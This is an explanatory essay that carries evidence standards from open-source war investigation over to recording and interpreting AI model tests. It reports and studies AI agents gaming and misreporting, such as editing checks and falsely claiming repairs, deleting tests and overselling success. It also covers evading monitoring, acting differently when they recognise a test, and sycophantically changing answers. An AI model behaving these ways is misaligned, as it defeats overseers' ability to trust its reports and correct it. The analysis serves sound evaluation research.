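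In the last phase, investigative analysis, she combines the evidence and looks for gaps. The clip shows smoke and damage but no aircraft, so the caption could still be wrong about the cause. She searches again and finds a video from another street that shows an object falling onto the roof just before the blast. A weapons specialist identifies the object as a bomb. The investigator can now say that a bomb hit the mill between 10.40 and 14.20 on 3 March, but she has no evidence of who dropped it. Her report should explain her method and include the gaps, along with anything that would help an accused person.

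### Why three reposts are one source

The mechanic's clip lasts 41 seconds. The other two posts contain the same 30 seconds of it, one with a news channel's logo. All three come from one camera, so if the mechanic gave the wrong date, all three are wrong.

Suppose one clip in five from this war has the wrong date. If three accounts repost the same clip, the chance that its date is wrong is still 20%. If three people filmed the event separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three have the date wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance would be higher if a rumour had misled all three.

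Hashes won't reveal that the posts are copies, because platforms usually recompress videos, which gives each copy a different hash. The investigator has to compare the camera angle, the first and last frames, and any shared mistakes in the captions. Written reports can also share a source. A charity and a newspaper may have interviewed the same witness, or a newspaper may quote a post whose author later cites the newspaper as confirmation, which the Protocol calls circular reporting. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when several teams test a model with the same faulty grading software and all get the same result.

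### The procedures for Yemen and Ukraine

The Protocol leaves each organisation to write its own working procedures. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, had already started writing theirs in 2018, for air strikes in Yemen. According to GLAN's *Yemen Hackathon Report*, the lawyers wanted the procedures to be "light touch" so that investigators could follow them without much delay.

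Bellingcat's *Methodology and Collection Protocol* for the Yemen project defines a single air strike as munitions that landed within 1,500 metres and 60 minutes of each other. The investigators based the distance on the fragmentation radius of a 1,000-pound bomb and admitted that the time limit was arbitrary. They marked original posts and reposts differently, and graded each incident as confirmed, likely, weak, another kind of explosion, unsubstantiated or unknown.

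The investigators needed at least three sources to call a strike "confirmed", ideally from different channels: posts by ordinary users, news media, reports by aid and human rights groups, and satellite or tracking data. They could not base a finding solely on material from a suspected perpetrator. The rule works only if the sources are independent, and a count of three doesn't guarantee that. Confirming an air strike also largely settled which side was responsible, because Bellingcat's investigators assumed that only the Saudi-led coalition and its allies had jets and drones in the war.

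By 2022 the partners' methods were much stricter than their earlier "light touch" approach. Bellingcat and GLAN's *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022) describes the work of a special unit that prepared material for courts. Investigators used separate devices and ran software that recorded every page they visited. They logged their search terms and explained any search whose purpose wasn't obvious. They credited a video to the earliest account they could find, even if they had first seen it elsewhere. They also had to look for evidence that might help a future defendant, such as signs of soldiers near a damaged building.

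The investigators dropped the formal grades and used phrases such as "appears to be" or "strongly suggests", but they were not to hedge when the evidence was certain. For example, a video posted on 12 March must show an event that happened on or before that date. They avoided calling casualties civilians, since that is partly a legal judgement, and preferred descriptions such as "a young male wearing jeans and a t-shirt". This approach suits a court, where judges decide how much weight to give the evidence. Newspaper readers have nobody to do that for them, so they might find the grades more useful.

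Bellingcat and GLAN also disagree slightly with the Berkeley Protocol about search engines. The Protocol treats personalised results as a source of bias that investigators should counteract, but Bellingcat's investigators found personalisation useful. One of them opened a fresh account for work on Ukraine and saw mainstream items such as BBC stories for about a week before the platforms began showing him the obscure local posts he wanted. The investigators relied on specific searches in several languages to keep the results broad, and doubted that clearing cookies would make much difference. Their approach seems reasonable for finding material, though anyone with a different account would find it harder to repeat the search exactly.

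### Mnemonic's archives

In both projects, the investigators left long-term preservation to others. The Yemeni Archive kept the Yemen material, and its parent organisation, Mnemonic, kept the material from Ukraine. Mnemonic gives each item a unique digital ID and stores it on secure servers, according to Rights CoLab. Mnemonic also runs Syrian, Sudanese and Ukrainian archives. The Syrian Archive adapted its workflow from a model that lawyers use for electronic documents, and began by listing credible sources and setting up a standard set of descriptive fields.

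Mnemonic works on a much larger scale than an investigator studying a single incident. Mehandru and Koenig report that by 2019 Mnemonic's Syrian Archive had gathered more than 1.4 million videos and verified only some of them. The Berkeley Protocol favours collecting items one at a time, partly to protect privacy, but accepts that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. Bulk collection suits war footage because platforms delete violent videos and nobody knows which ones a prosecutor will want ten years later. However, it creates a huge store of unverified material, much of it showing people who never agreed to be included.

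Even a careful archive can't be sure that every court will accept its records. According to GLAN's *Metadata Schema*, the Syrian and Yemeni archives had no universally accepted legal standard to follow when they chose their descriptive fields, so they consulted several international investigative bodies. The Engine Room's *Research Findings* likewise reports no single standard way for civil society groups to pass their evidence to the bodies that deal with past abuses.

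### Voluntary rules and slow work

These standards are all voluntary, and nobody certifies the groups that claim to follow them. Bellingcat and GLAN concluded that their procedures complied with the Berkeley Protocol, and they may well be right, but this was their own assessment. Other people use the field's reputation without doing the work. GIJN complains of a surge since October 2023 in X accounts that have a verification badge and "OSINT" (open-source intelligence) in their profiles, many of which publish poor analysis. Readers learn more from checking whether an account links to its sources than from the label.

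The rules also suit courts better than breaking news. The Protocol's drafters acknowledged they might be asking for more than journalists usually do. Bellingcat and GLAN assumed that an organisation could pay for secure equipment and let its investigators work "quite slowly", and suggested a lighter version for groups with volunteers. Bellingcat "firewalled" its legal unit from the rest of the organisation, including its quick monitoring of the war. That unit seems to have closed, since GLAN's *Justice and Accountability Unit* now describes it in the past tense.

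A reporter with an hour to check a clip can't follow the whole procedure, but she can still save the page, look for the earliest copy and tell readers what she doesn't know. If the clip is later needed in court, shortcuts may weaken it as evidence without ruling it out. Bellingcat and GLAN point out that lacking a full written method does not by itself make an organisation's evidence inadmissible.

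### Generated video

Under the content check, a video is more credible if it matches a real place. A match is good evidence only if a fake would probably not match, and generative AI has made matching fakes much easier to produce.

In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights group WITNESS discuss a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, Iran. Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June 2025 as a recording of a security camera's screen. Some fact-checkers judged it genuine after matching the buildings and comparing it with other verified footage, and one worked out the coordinates of two strikes. AI detection specialists found blurred patches that suggested editing, and thought the blast moved people and motorcycles unnaturally. The experts never agreed on whether the video was genuine.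 Nobody disputed that the strike had happened, so the fact-checkers could have been right about that and still have misjudged the video.

The video models of 2025 still made mistakes that a careful investigator could find, such as wrong buildings and inconsistent shadows. The WITNESS staff did not expect such mistakes to last, and investigators can't count on finding them now. They may learn more by tracing a clip to the person who filmed it, obtaining the original file, and finding footage from someone unconnected to that person. But the Berkeley Protocol classifies information obtained by talking to internet users as closed-source, and the Ukraine investigators could not contact a source without permission. Some of the best remaining checks are therefore not open-source work in the strict sense, and investigators need police, lawyers or reporters to do them.

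Satellite images are useful for comparison if the investigator gets them directly from the provider. A satellite image posted online deserves as much suspicion as a video. The cover of the Protocol's 2020 edition shows a fake satellite image that the computer scientist Ahmed Elgamal made with an AI platform called Playform.

Investigators have also begun to use chatbots for verification, which makes their work harder to repeat. WITNESS staff showed Google's Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, and it identified the city correctly. When they told it they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires, it changed its answer to match and added supporting details. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but an investigator who relies on a chatbot's answer should still record the model and the exact wording of her question, as she would record a search term.

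### Evidence that the standards help

The Berkeley Protocol was meant to make findings more accurate and easier for courts to use by making investigators' methods consistent. The relevant cases are encouraging, but they don't show how much the written standards contributed and how much was due to careful investigators.

The "Syrian Hero Boy" video seemed to show a boy rescuing a girl under gunfire, but its makers had staged it in Malta. The Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations* notes that many reporters declined to show it because they could not verify its source, while many who presented it as real had ignored or undervalued the source check. That check clearly helped in this case. But the case became well known because the video was false, so it doesn't show how often the same caution leads reporters to reject genuine videos.

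The Yemen project offers a rough comparison. Its investigators analysed videos and photographs before adding reports from human rights groups and the media. Bellingcat says that a basic review of open sources led to conclusions comparable to those of people who documented the strikes on the spot. It gives no rate of agreement, and the investigators may already have known what those people had found.

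To test whether evidence would be accepted in court, Bellingcat and GLAN held a mock hearing in 2021, where lawyers challenged a piece of evidence as they might in an English court. The exercise helped the partners revise their draft, but no defendant's liberty was at stake. Real courts have accepted digital evidence in important cases. Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025) describes it as crucial to two convictions in 2025, one in Frankfurt for crimes against humanity and war crimes, and one in Paris for complicity in war crimes. The Frankfurt evidence included the "Caesar photos" of torture victims, which a defector had smuggled out of Syria, so that part of the case did not rest on open-source work. The judges in the MH17 trial relied on online images after experts had examined them individually. None of these cases shows that a court trusted an item because someone had followed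 a particular protocol.

To test the Protocol directly, researchers could give two groups of equally experienced investigators the same hundred clips, some of them false, and ask only one group to follow it. Comparing the groups' errors would show how much accuracy the Protocol adds. The test would also show how many genuine clips the group using the Protocol rejected or didn't have time to reach.

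## Recording a model test so that others can check it

An investigator can save a video that already exists, but an evaluator creates her evidence by running the test, and her files may be the only trace of what the model did. Any other copy usually belongs to the company whose model she tested. She therefore needs an evidence record, meaning everything another person would need to check or repeat the test.

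Few published AI test results come with a record that would let others check them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and software logs. The platform that ran the model was missing from 98% of them. Across 31 reporting formats, an average of 23% of results included the temperature setting. Such gaps make scores hard to compare. Two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the same exam questions, 63.7 and 48.8, differed because the testers had used different testing software.

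Batzner and colleagues designed a shared format for such results. The field list in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) requires contributors to state the tester's relationship to the developer, but lets them omit the time of the test and the version of the software that ran the model. These low requirements let the project include older results, which helps research on testing as a whole, but a result that meets them could still have too little detail to settle a dispute.

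In July 2026, ten government testing bodies asked third-party evaluators to record more. Their guidance, *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and of any model that grades its answers, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability, but the same list works for tests of how a model behaves.

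### A complete record for an invented finding

Suppose an independent researcher tests Heron 3, an invented model, as a programming agent. She gives it small programs that fail an automatic check and tells it to repair them without editing the checks. In some attempts the model edits the check and reports that it has repaired the program.

Before the main run, she writes down her question and grading rules so that she can't adjust them later to fit the results. She tries out her instructions on separate programs and notes what she changed, why, and what difference it made. She confirms with a few small runs that the logs are complete, then does the full run without changing anything. Her scaffold saves each reply unaltered, including the technical details that a chat window would hide. The same evening, she hashes the files, sends a copy to an outside archive and keeps the originals untouched,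 as an investigator would with a video.

| Field | Entry | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Heron 3 edited a check against instructions and reported a repair in 14 of 120 attempts | Compare the claim with the evidence |
| Tester | Independent researcher who paid for her own access and has no ties to the developer | Consider possible bias |
| Model and provider | heron-3-2026-09-14, through the developer's own service; every reply named this version | Rule out another version or host |
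| Date and time | 12 October 2026, 09.10 to 15.45 UTC, with a time for each reply | Match the run to known updates or faults |
| System prompt (the standing instructions given before the task) | Full text, including "Do not edit the checks" | See whether the wording encouraged the behaviour |
| Tasks | 40 programs, three attempts each | Look for faulty or impossible tasks |
| Scaffold and tools | Code version 7be21c; terminal and file editor; no internet; at most 40 steps | Rebuild the same set-up |
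| Settings | Temperature 1.0; high reasoning effort; normal safeguards on | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
| Attempts | 124 started, of which 4 ended in server errors and 120 finished; 60 earlier trial runs, labelled as trials | Check that she did not select the striking ones |
| Transcripts | Every prompt, reply, command and file change from all 184 runs | Look for other explanations |
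| Grading | A script found edited checks in 19 finished attempts. A second model, whose version and instructions she saved, judged that 17 of these ended with a claim of repair. Two people read all 19 and rejected 3 of the 17 | Grade the attempts again |
| Hashes | One for each file and one for the whole collection, beginning e41d, which the archive received at 16.20 | Show that the files have not changed since then |

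The entry for model and provider needs care because the model a researcher requests is not always the one that answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters blocked many prompts about biology and cybersecurity. A blocked prompt led to either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the tester had connected. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer.

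Saving the whole reply keeps a record of which models produced it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for customers, recommends checking the usage data that come with each reply, which list every model that worked on it. The visible marker is less reliable, because once a conversation has switched to the weaker model, later questions may go straight to that model without a marker.

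The record of a test needs to describe the scaffold, which can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, where the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI reported a much higher score when it kept the reasoning and summarised older material. *ARC Prize Verified* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, now uses both kinds of scaffold and labels the results separately. The record also needs to include any limits on effort, because they can affect the score too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the AI Security Institute in which performance rose by up to 59% when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100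 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Readers need to see the failed and uneventful attempts to interpret the striking ones. If the researcher published only the 14 striking transcripts, readers could not tell whether she had made 120 attempts or 12,000. Her record should also include the four crashed attempts, in case somebody disagrees with her decision to exclude them from the analysis.

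Full transcripts let others check what a score is based on. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests and compared the results with the official ones answer by answer, which revealed problems that nobody could have identified from the final scores. In one official set, one model's answers were blank and had scored zero, although the model produced text when the team ran it. On another test, the rerun had selected different questions because supporting software had changed.

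### Why a repeat test can give a different result

Even with a complete record, a second researcher should compare how often a result occurs over many attempts, not expect identical text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most likely next word, but according to the government guidance, answers vary even then. Providers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences. When two words are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

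Companies also change their products. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

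An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code on 3 March, 5 March, 28 March and 17 April could have tested four different set-ups under one model name. Anthropic had told users about the lower default, but it did not know about the bug. The changes did not affect prompts sent through the company's API, the interface for other programs, so the record has to state which route the evaluator used. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the complaints in its own tests, and it credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the causes.

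Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has changed. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a team of developers asked Google whether it had replaced the model without renaming it. Their results had become less consistent, although they had not changed their settings since April. The drop in consistency does not prove that Google changed anything, but dated outputs from before and after it would let the team measure the difference.

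A company can also weaken a model deliberately without telling the user. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building advanced AI models, in ways that would "not be visible to the user", according to company documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An evaluator measuring how well the model does AI research could have been in that share, and nothing in her files would have shown it. After researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. For its later Opus 5 models, Anthropic promises to announce each automatic switch to another model and label the answer with the model that gave it.

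Sometimes the tested version becomes unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days of its release, and outside testers could not repeat their work until access returned. Once a developer permanently retires a model, testers can only re-examine the saved outputs.

If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), other companies can host the model, but they may not run it the same way. Some store the weights less precisely to save memory, and others use the wrong settings. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of tests for detecting these differences, which the company released in April 2026.

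Unofficial resellers are riskier still. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of them whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing each model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers did not match the model the reseller claimed to provide. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly when accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some resellers' versions gave much more harmful answers than the official model, and others gave less harmful ones. A researcher who trusted the reseller's label could therefore have blamed a company for answers its model never gave.

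### Showing that the model wrote the transcript

Matching hashes do not show that a model wrote the transcripts. The researcher could have typed all 14 conversations herself before hashing them and sending them to the archive. Investigators can check a video against real streets and shadows, but a fake transcript only has to sound like the model. A screenshot adds little evidence, because anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it.

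Some chat services let users publish a conversation at a link on the company's own website. This is easy and fairly convincing, since a forger would have to get the text into the company's system. But the shared page may leave out settings or earlier instructions that shaped the answer, and the user or the company can delete it. It also shows only one conversation that somebody chose to share, and it doesn't help with automated tests through an API.

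A witness can support a much larger test. She should do more than watch a screen, because the evaluator's computer could be connected to a program that imitates the model. Ideally she opens her own account with the provider, starts the test herself and keeps a copy of the logs. The evaluator has to arrange this beforehand, so this works better for confirming a result than for recording an unexpected discovery.

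The company that provides the model is best placed to confirm a transcript. Replies often carry an identification number, which the company can look up if it still has the data. It could also sign each reply with a cryptographic key so that anyone could later check where the text came from. Because the company has an interest in the answer, its confirmation of an embarrassing transcript is strong evidence, but a bare denial is much weaker. The company should have to support a denial with logs that others can examine, as the judges in the MH17 case expected of the missile's manufacturer.

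Rerunning the test with a second team is usually more useful than authenticating the original files, because most readers care mainly about whether the model behaves as reported. If the second team finds the behaviour in 11 of 120 attempts, it hardly matters whether every line of the first 14 transcripts is genuine. The second team should use its own account and grade the answers independently, or it may repeat the first team's mistakes. A rerun is less useful if the behaviour is very rare or the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. The dispute then depends on the original transcripts, so a witness or the provider's confirmation matters more.

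Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can download the same weights, compare their hash and run the test without asking permission. The surrounding software also has to match, so the record needs the versions of those files too. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who tried to reproduce Kimi K2's results found that they depended on the version of its chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the format the model expects.

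Researchers with a local copy of a model can also check whether a host is serving that model. *API-TAIL* (2026) generates answers from the local copy under many legitimate settings and measures how unusual they get. It then counts the host's answers that remain too unusual at every temperature. This can expose a host that secretly uses another model for a fraction of requests, but only across many answers, so it can't authenticate a single conversation. Researchers also can't use it on closed models, because they have no local copy to compare.

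### Publishing the tests or holding them back

If the researcher publishes everything, readers can regrade the attempts and find faulty tasks that she missed. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends sharing everything by default except dangerous details and some test questions. Publishing the questions is a problem because developers train models on text from the internet. A later version of Heron might learn from her 40 published programs to leave those checks alone but still edit others.

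Evaluators sometimes add a canary string to test material. This unique piece of text helps developers filter the material out of training data and helps others detect whether a model has trained on it. The Canadian institute doubts that anyone can reliably keep public information out of training data. It also warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to keep a large share of their questions private.

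A developer's servers receive every prompt, so the developer can see test questions that are withheld from the public. ARC Prize Foundation therefore calls the puzzles it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It requires providers to agree not to keep them, replaces its tests roughly once a year, and watches for suspicious changes in the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. However, a company that keeps no prompts or answers can't later confirm that a transcript is genuine.

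A middle course is to publish part of the record and give all of it to a trusted reviewer. Before the main run, the Heron researcher could pick 10 of the 40 programs at random, and later publish their 30 transcripts along with her method, her grading rules and the hash of the whole collection. The reviewer would confirm that the hash matches, regrade the attempts and rerun some of the programs. If 4 of the 30 public attempts and 10 of the 90 private ones showed the behaviour, readers could check the first figure themselves and would have to rely on the reviewer only for the second. The private programs would also remain useful for testing later versions. If Heron 4 behaves perfectly on the public programs but not on the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones.

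ARC Prize Foundation checks some of the high scores that outside teams claim on its puzzles by inspecting the teams' code and running it on semi-private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the new score if it is within three percentage points of the public score. An academic panel reviews the foundation's methods, but not each result.

The Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties, including government institutes, are well suited to keeping private tests. The US standards agency, NIST, began a programme of this kind in August 2026. It runs models on hidden data in a secure environment and started with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). NIST designed the programme to run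 tests, not to check other people's transcripts. An unaffiliated researcher who wants transcripts checked may have to ask a university group or another evaluator, and should agree in writing that the reviewer may publish any disagreement.

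## Claiming no more than the tests show

A complete evidence record lets others check what a model did in a test, but the evaluator still has to decide how much to conclude from it. The people who accused four Russian soldiers of shooting down MH17 read too much into a personnel list. An evaluator makes the same kind of mistake if she sees a model cheat in a few dozen artificial tasks and announces that it cheats its users.

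### Four claims and the evidence for each

Broader claims about a model's behaviour are harder to support. The examples in this table are about Heron 3, the invented programming agent that sometimes edits checks it should leave alone.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Heron 3 edited a check at least once | One authentic transcript, with other explanations ruled out |
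| Rate | Heron 3 edits a check in about 12% of attempts at these tasks, with these settings | Many runs, all of them counted, a grader of known accuracy, and a margin of error |
| Ordinary use | Heron 3 edits checks when programmers use it at work | Real sessions, or tests that demonstrably resemble them |
| Absence | Heron 3 cannot, or will not, edit checks | Many clean runs, a serious attempt to produce the behaviour, and grounds for thinking the model acts the same way outside tests |

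An occurrence claim can be enough. If a model breaks into a real company's network once, nobody needs a success rate before taking it seriously. The evaluator should still say how many times she tried, because more attempts make at least one success more likely. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long hacking scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. The first figure matters more to an attacker who can retry cheaply, and the second to a customer who wants reliable work. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $5 and 2% succeed, an attacker pays an average of $250 per success, which may not be much of an obstacle.

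Even a large number of incidents doesn't establish how often they happen. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and labels them "Reports, not verified events". It rates 3.4% of them as severe. That figure is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without one, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents cause severe harm.

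### How many runs a rate needs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times and it fails 12 times. (The numbers in this part are invented.) Her best estimate of the failure rate is 12%, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share *p* in *n* independent runs, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

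For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. If many evaluators repeated the test and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. So she can say that the model fails fairly often on these tasks, but not that it is worse than a rival that failed 9 times in 100.

Now suppose she sees no failures in 300 runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not rates below it. At a 1% failure rate, a product that handles a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs.

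These calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario usually aren't. If a model finds a loophole in one run, it will probably find it again in the next. Suppose an evaluation runs each of 25 scenarios 40 times, for 1,000 runs in all. Suppose also that the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always turn out alike. Statisticians divide the number of runs by the "design effect", which is 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.3, or 12.7. The 1,000 runs therefore provide about as much information as 79 independent ones.

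More runs of the same scenarios would hardly help. Five runs of each would give the evaluator the equivalent of 57 independent runs, and an unlimited number would give her only 83. If she instead spread her 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios, at five runs each, she would have the equivalent of about 455. This is a good reason to write more scenarios before paying for more repetitions, although writing a good scenario takes much longer than rerunning one.

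The interval also doesn't cover changes in the test conditions, which can affect results far more than chance does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 20,111 agents built on six frontier models worked on tasks with automatic checks. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Either figure would mislead readers who didn't know which condition it came from. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tested older models such as OpenAI's o3, found that even simple changes to a prompt affected the results so much that such tests were noisy and easy to game. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using several wordings and reporting the result for each.

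### When the grader is wrong

A rate also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether a run shows the behaviour. In large tests this is usually another model. Graders miss some real cases and flag some false ones, and when the behaviour is rare, even a good grader's flags can be mostly false alarms.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of 10,000 test runs, or 100 runs. A grader that catches 90% of the cheating flags 90 of those runs. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest runs, that adds 198 flags, so only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, are correct. An evaluator who counted every flag as cheating would report a cheating rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If the model cheated in half of its runs, about 98% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

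If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, she can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the result a lot. If she assumed a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, she would get 1.6%, and if she assumed 2.5%, she would get 0.4%. There are only 288 flags, so it is safer for people to read them all.

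Reading the flagged runs does not reveal the cheating that the grader missed. In this example the grader passes 9,712 runs, and only 10 of them contain cheating, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how much cheating its automatic monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had already identified. It had also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It still described its cheating figures as lower bounds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing a model grader with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree.

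The evidence on model graders is fairly encouraging for clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching cheating on programming problems against human review: a model grader, a detector for edited test files, and extra tests hidden from the agent. The model grader was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little. But the cases that lead to arguments with companies are the ambiguous ones.

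Human readers can also misjudge a run. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) skimmed the runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had flagged, and found the model's explanations so convincing that the flags looked like bugs. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed numbers in its own code. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids relying on anyone's judgement by building loopholes into tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count for those loopholes reliable, but an agent may also cheat in a way nobody planted.

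### From the test to ordinary use

Evaluators often write tasks that give the model an opportunity or a reason to misbehave, since they would otherwise have to pay for thousands of uneventful runs. This is a sensible way to find out whether the model will ever misbehave when it has the chance. But ordinary work may offer far fewer chances, so we can't assume that the rate of misbehavior in a test is the rate the public would see.

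Real sessions are the best evidence. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), researchers at Transluce analysed 8,600 of them, from a public dataset and from Transluce's own coding agent traffic. They found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. These figures support a claim about ordinary use, at least among people like those in the two collections. Lawyers or accountants who use agents may have quite different experiences.

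Few outsiders can get such data, because the largest collections of sessions belong to the AI companies and contain their customers' private work. An evaluator without access to real sessions can ask programmers for recent tasks to use in her test, and she can report how she chose them. If she does neither, she should draw no conclusions about ordinary use.

### Why absence is hardest to show

"The model cannot do this" and "the model will not do this" are different claims, and they go wrong for different reasons.

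A claim that a model cannot do something is only as strong as the effort made to elicit the ability. The model may have failed because it had a poor scaffold, ran out of budget or refused the task. The task may also have been impossible, as some of the puzzles were in Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models. OpenAI advises evaluators to count refusals, look for broken tasks, and call a result a lower bound if performance was still improving when the budget ran out. In hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, a tenfold budget raised results by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tested, so the institute could report what the model achieved with that budget but not the model's limit.

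The same applies to safeguards. The institute's experts found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, and they built a scaffold that reused it throughout long tasks. An evaluator who had tried only simple prompts might have found that the safeguards held, which would have been a fair result for casual misuse but dangerous to apply to experts.

The International Network recommends dividing a test's tasks into three separate groups so that the tasks used for refining prompts don't count toward the final score. The groups would be perhaps two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the total for refining prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. An outsider with a small test of 40 programs would have only 8 to 12 for the final score, so she might do better to refine her prompts on material from somebody else's test.

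Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access and time make outside evaluators more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. Finding a capability with poor tools is strong evidence that the model has it, but finding nothing with those tools is very little evidence that the model lacks it. An evaluator who finds nothing should therefore describe what she tried, for example "two people spent 60 hours and did not get the model to do it".

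A claim that a model will not do something also has to account for evaluation awareness. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a task peralice used to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence might also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, the result makes it harder to infer a model's everyday conduct from its conduct in tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, 300 clean runs put a limit only on its failure rate in tests.

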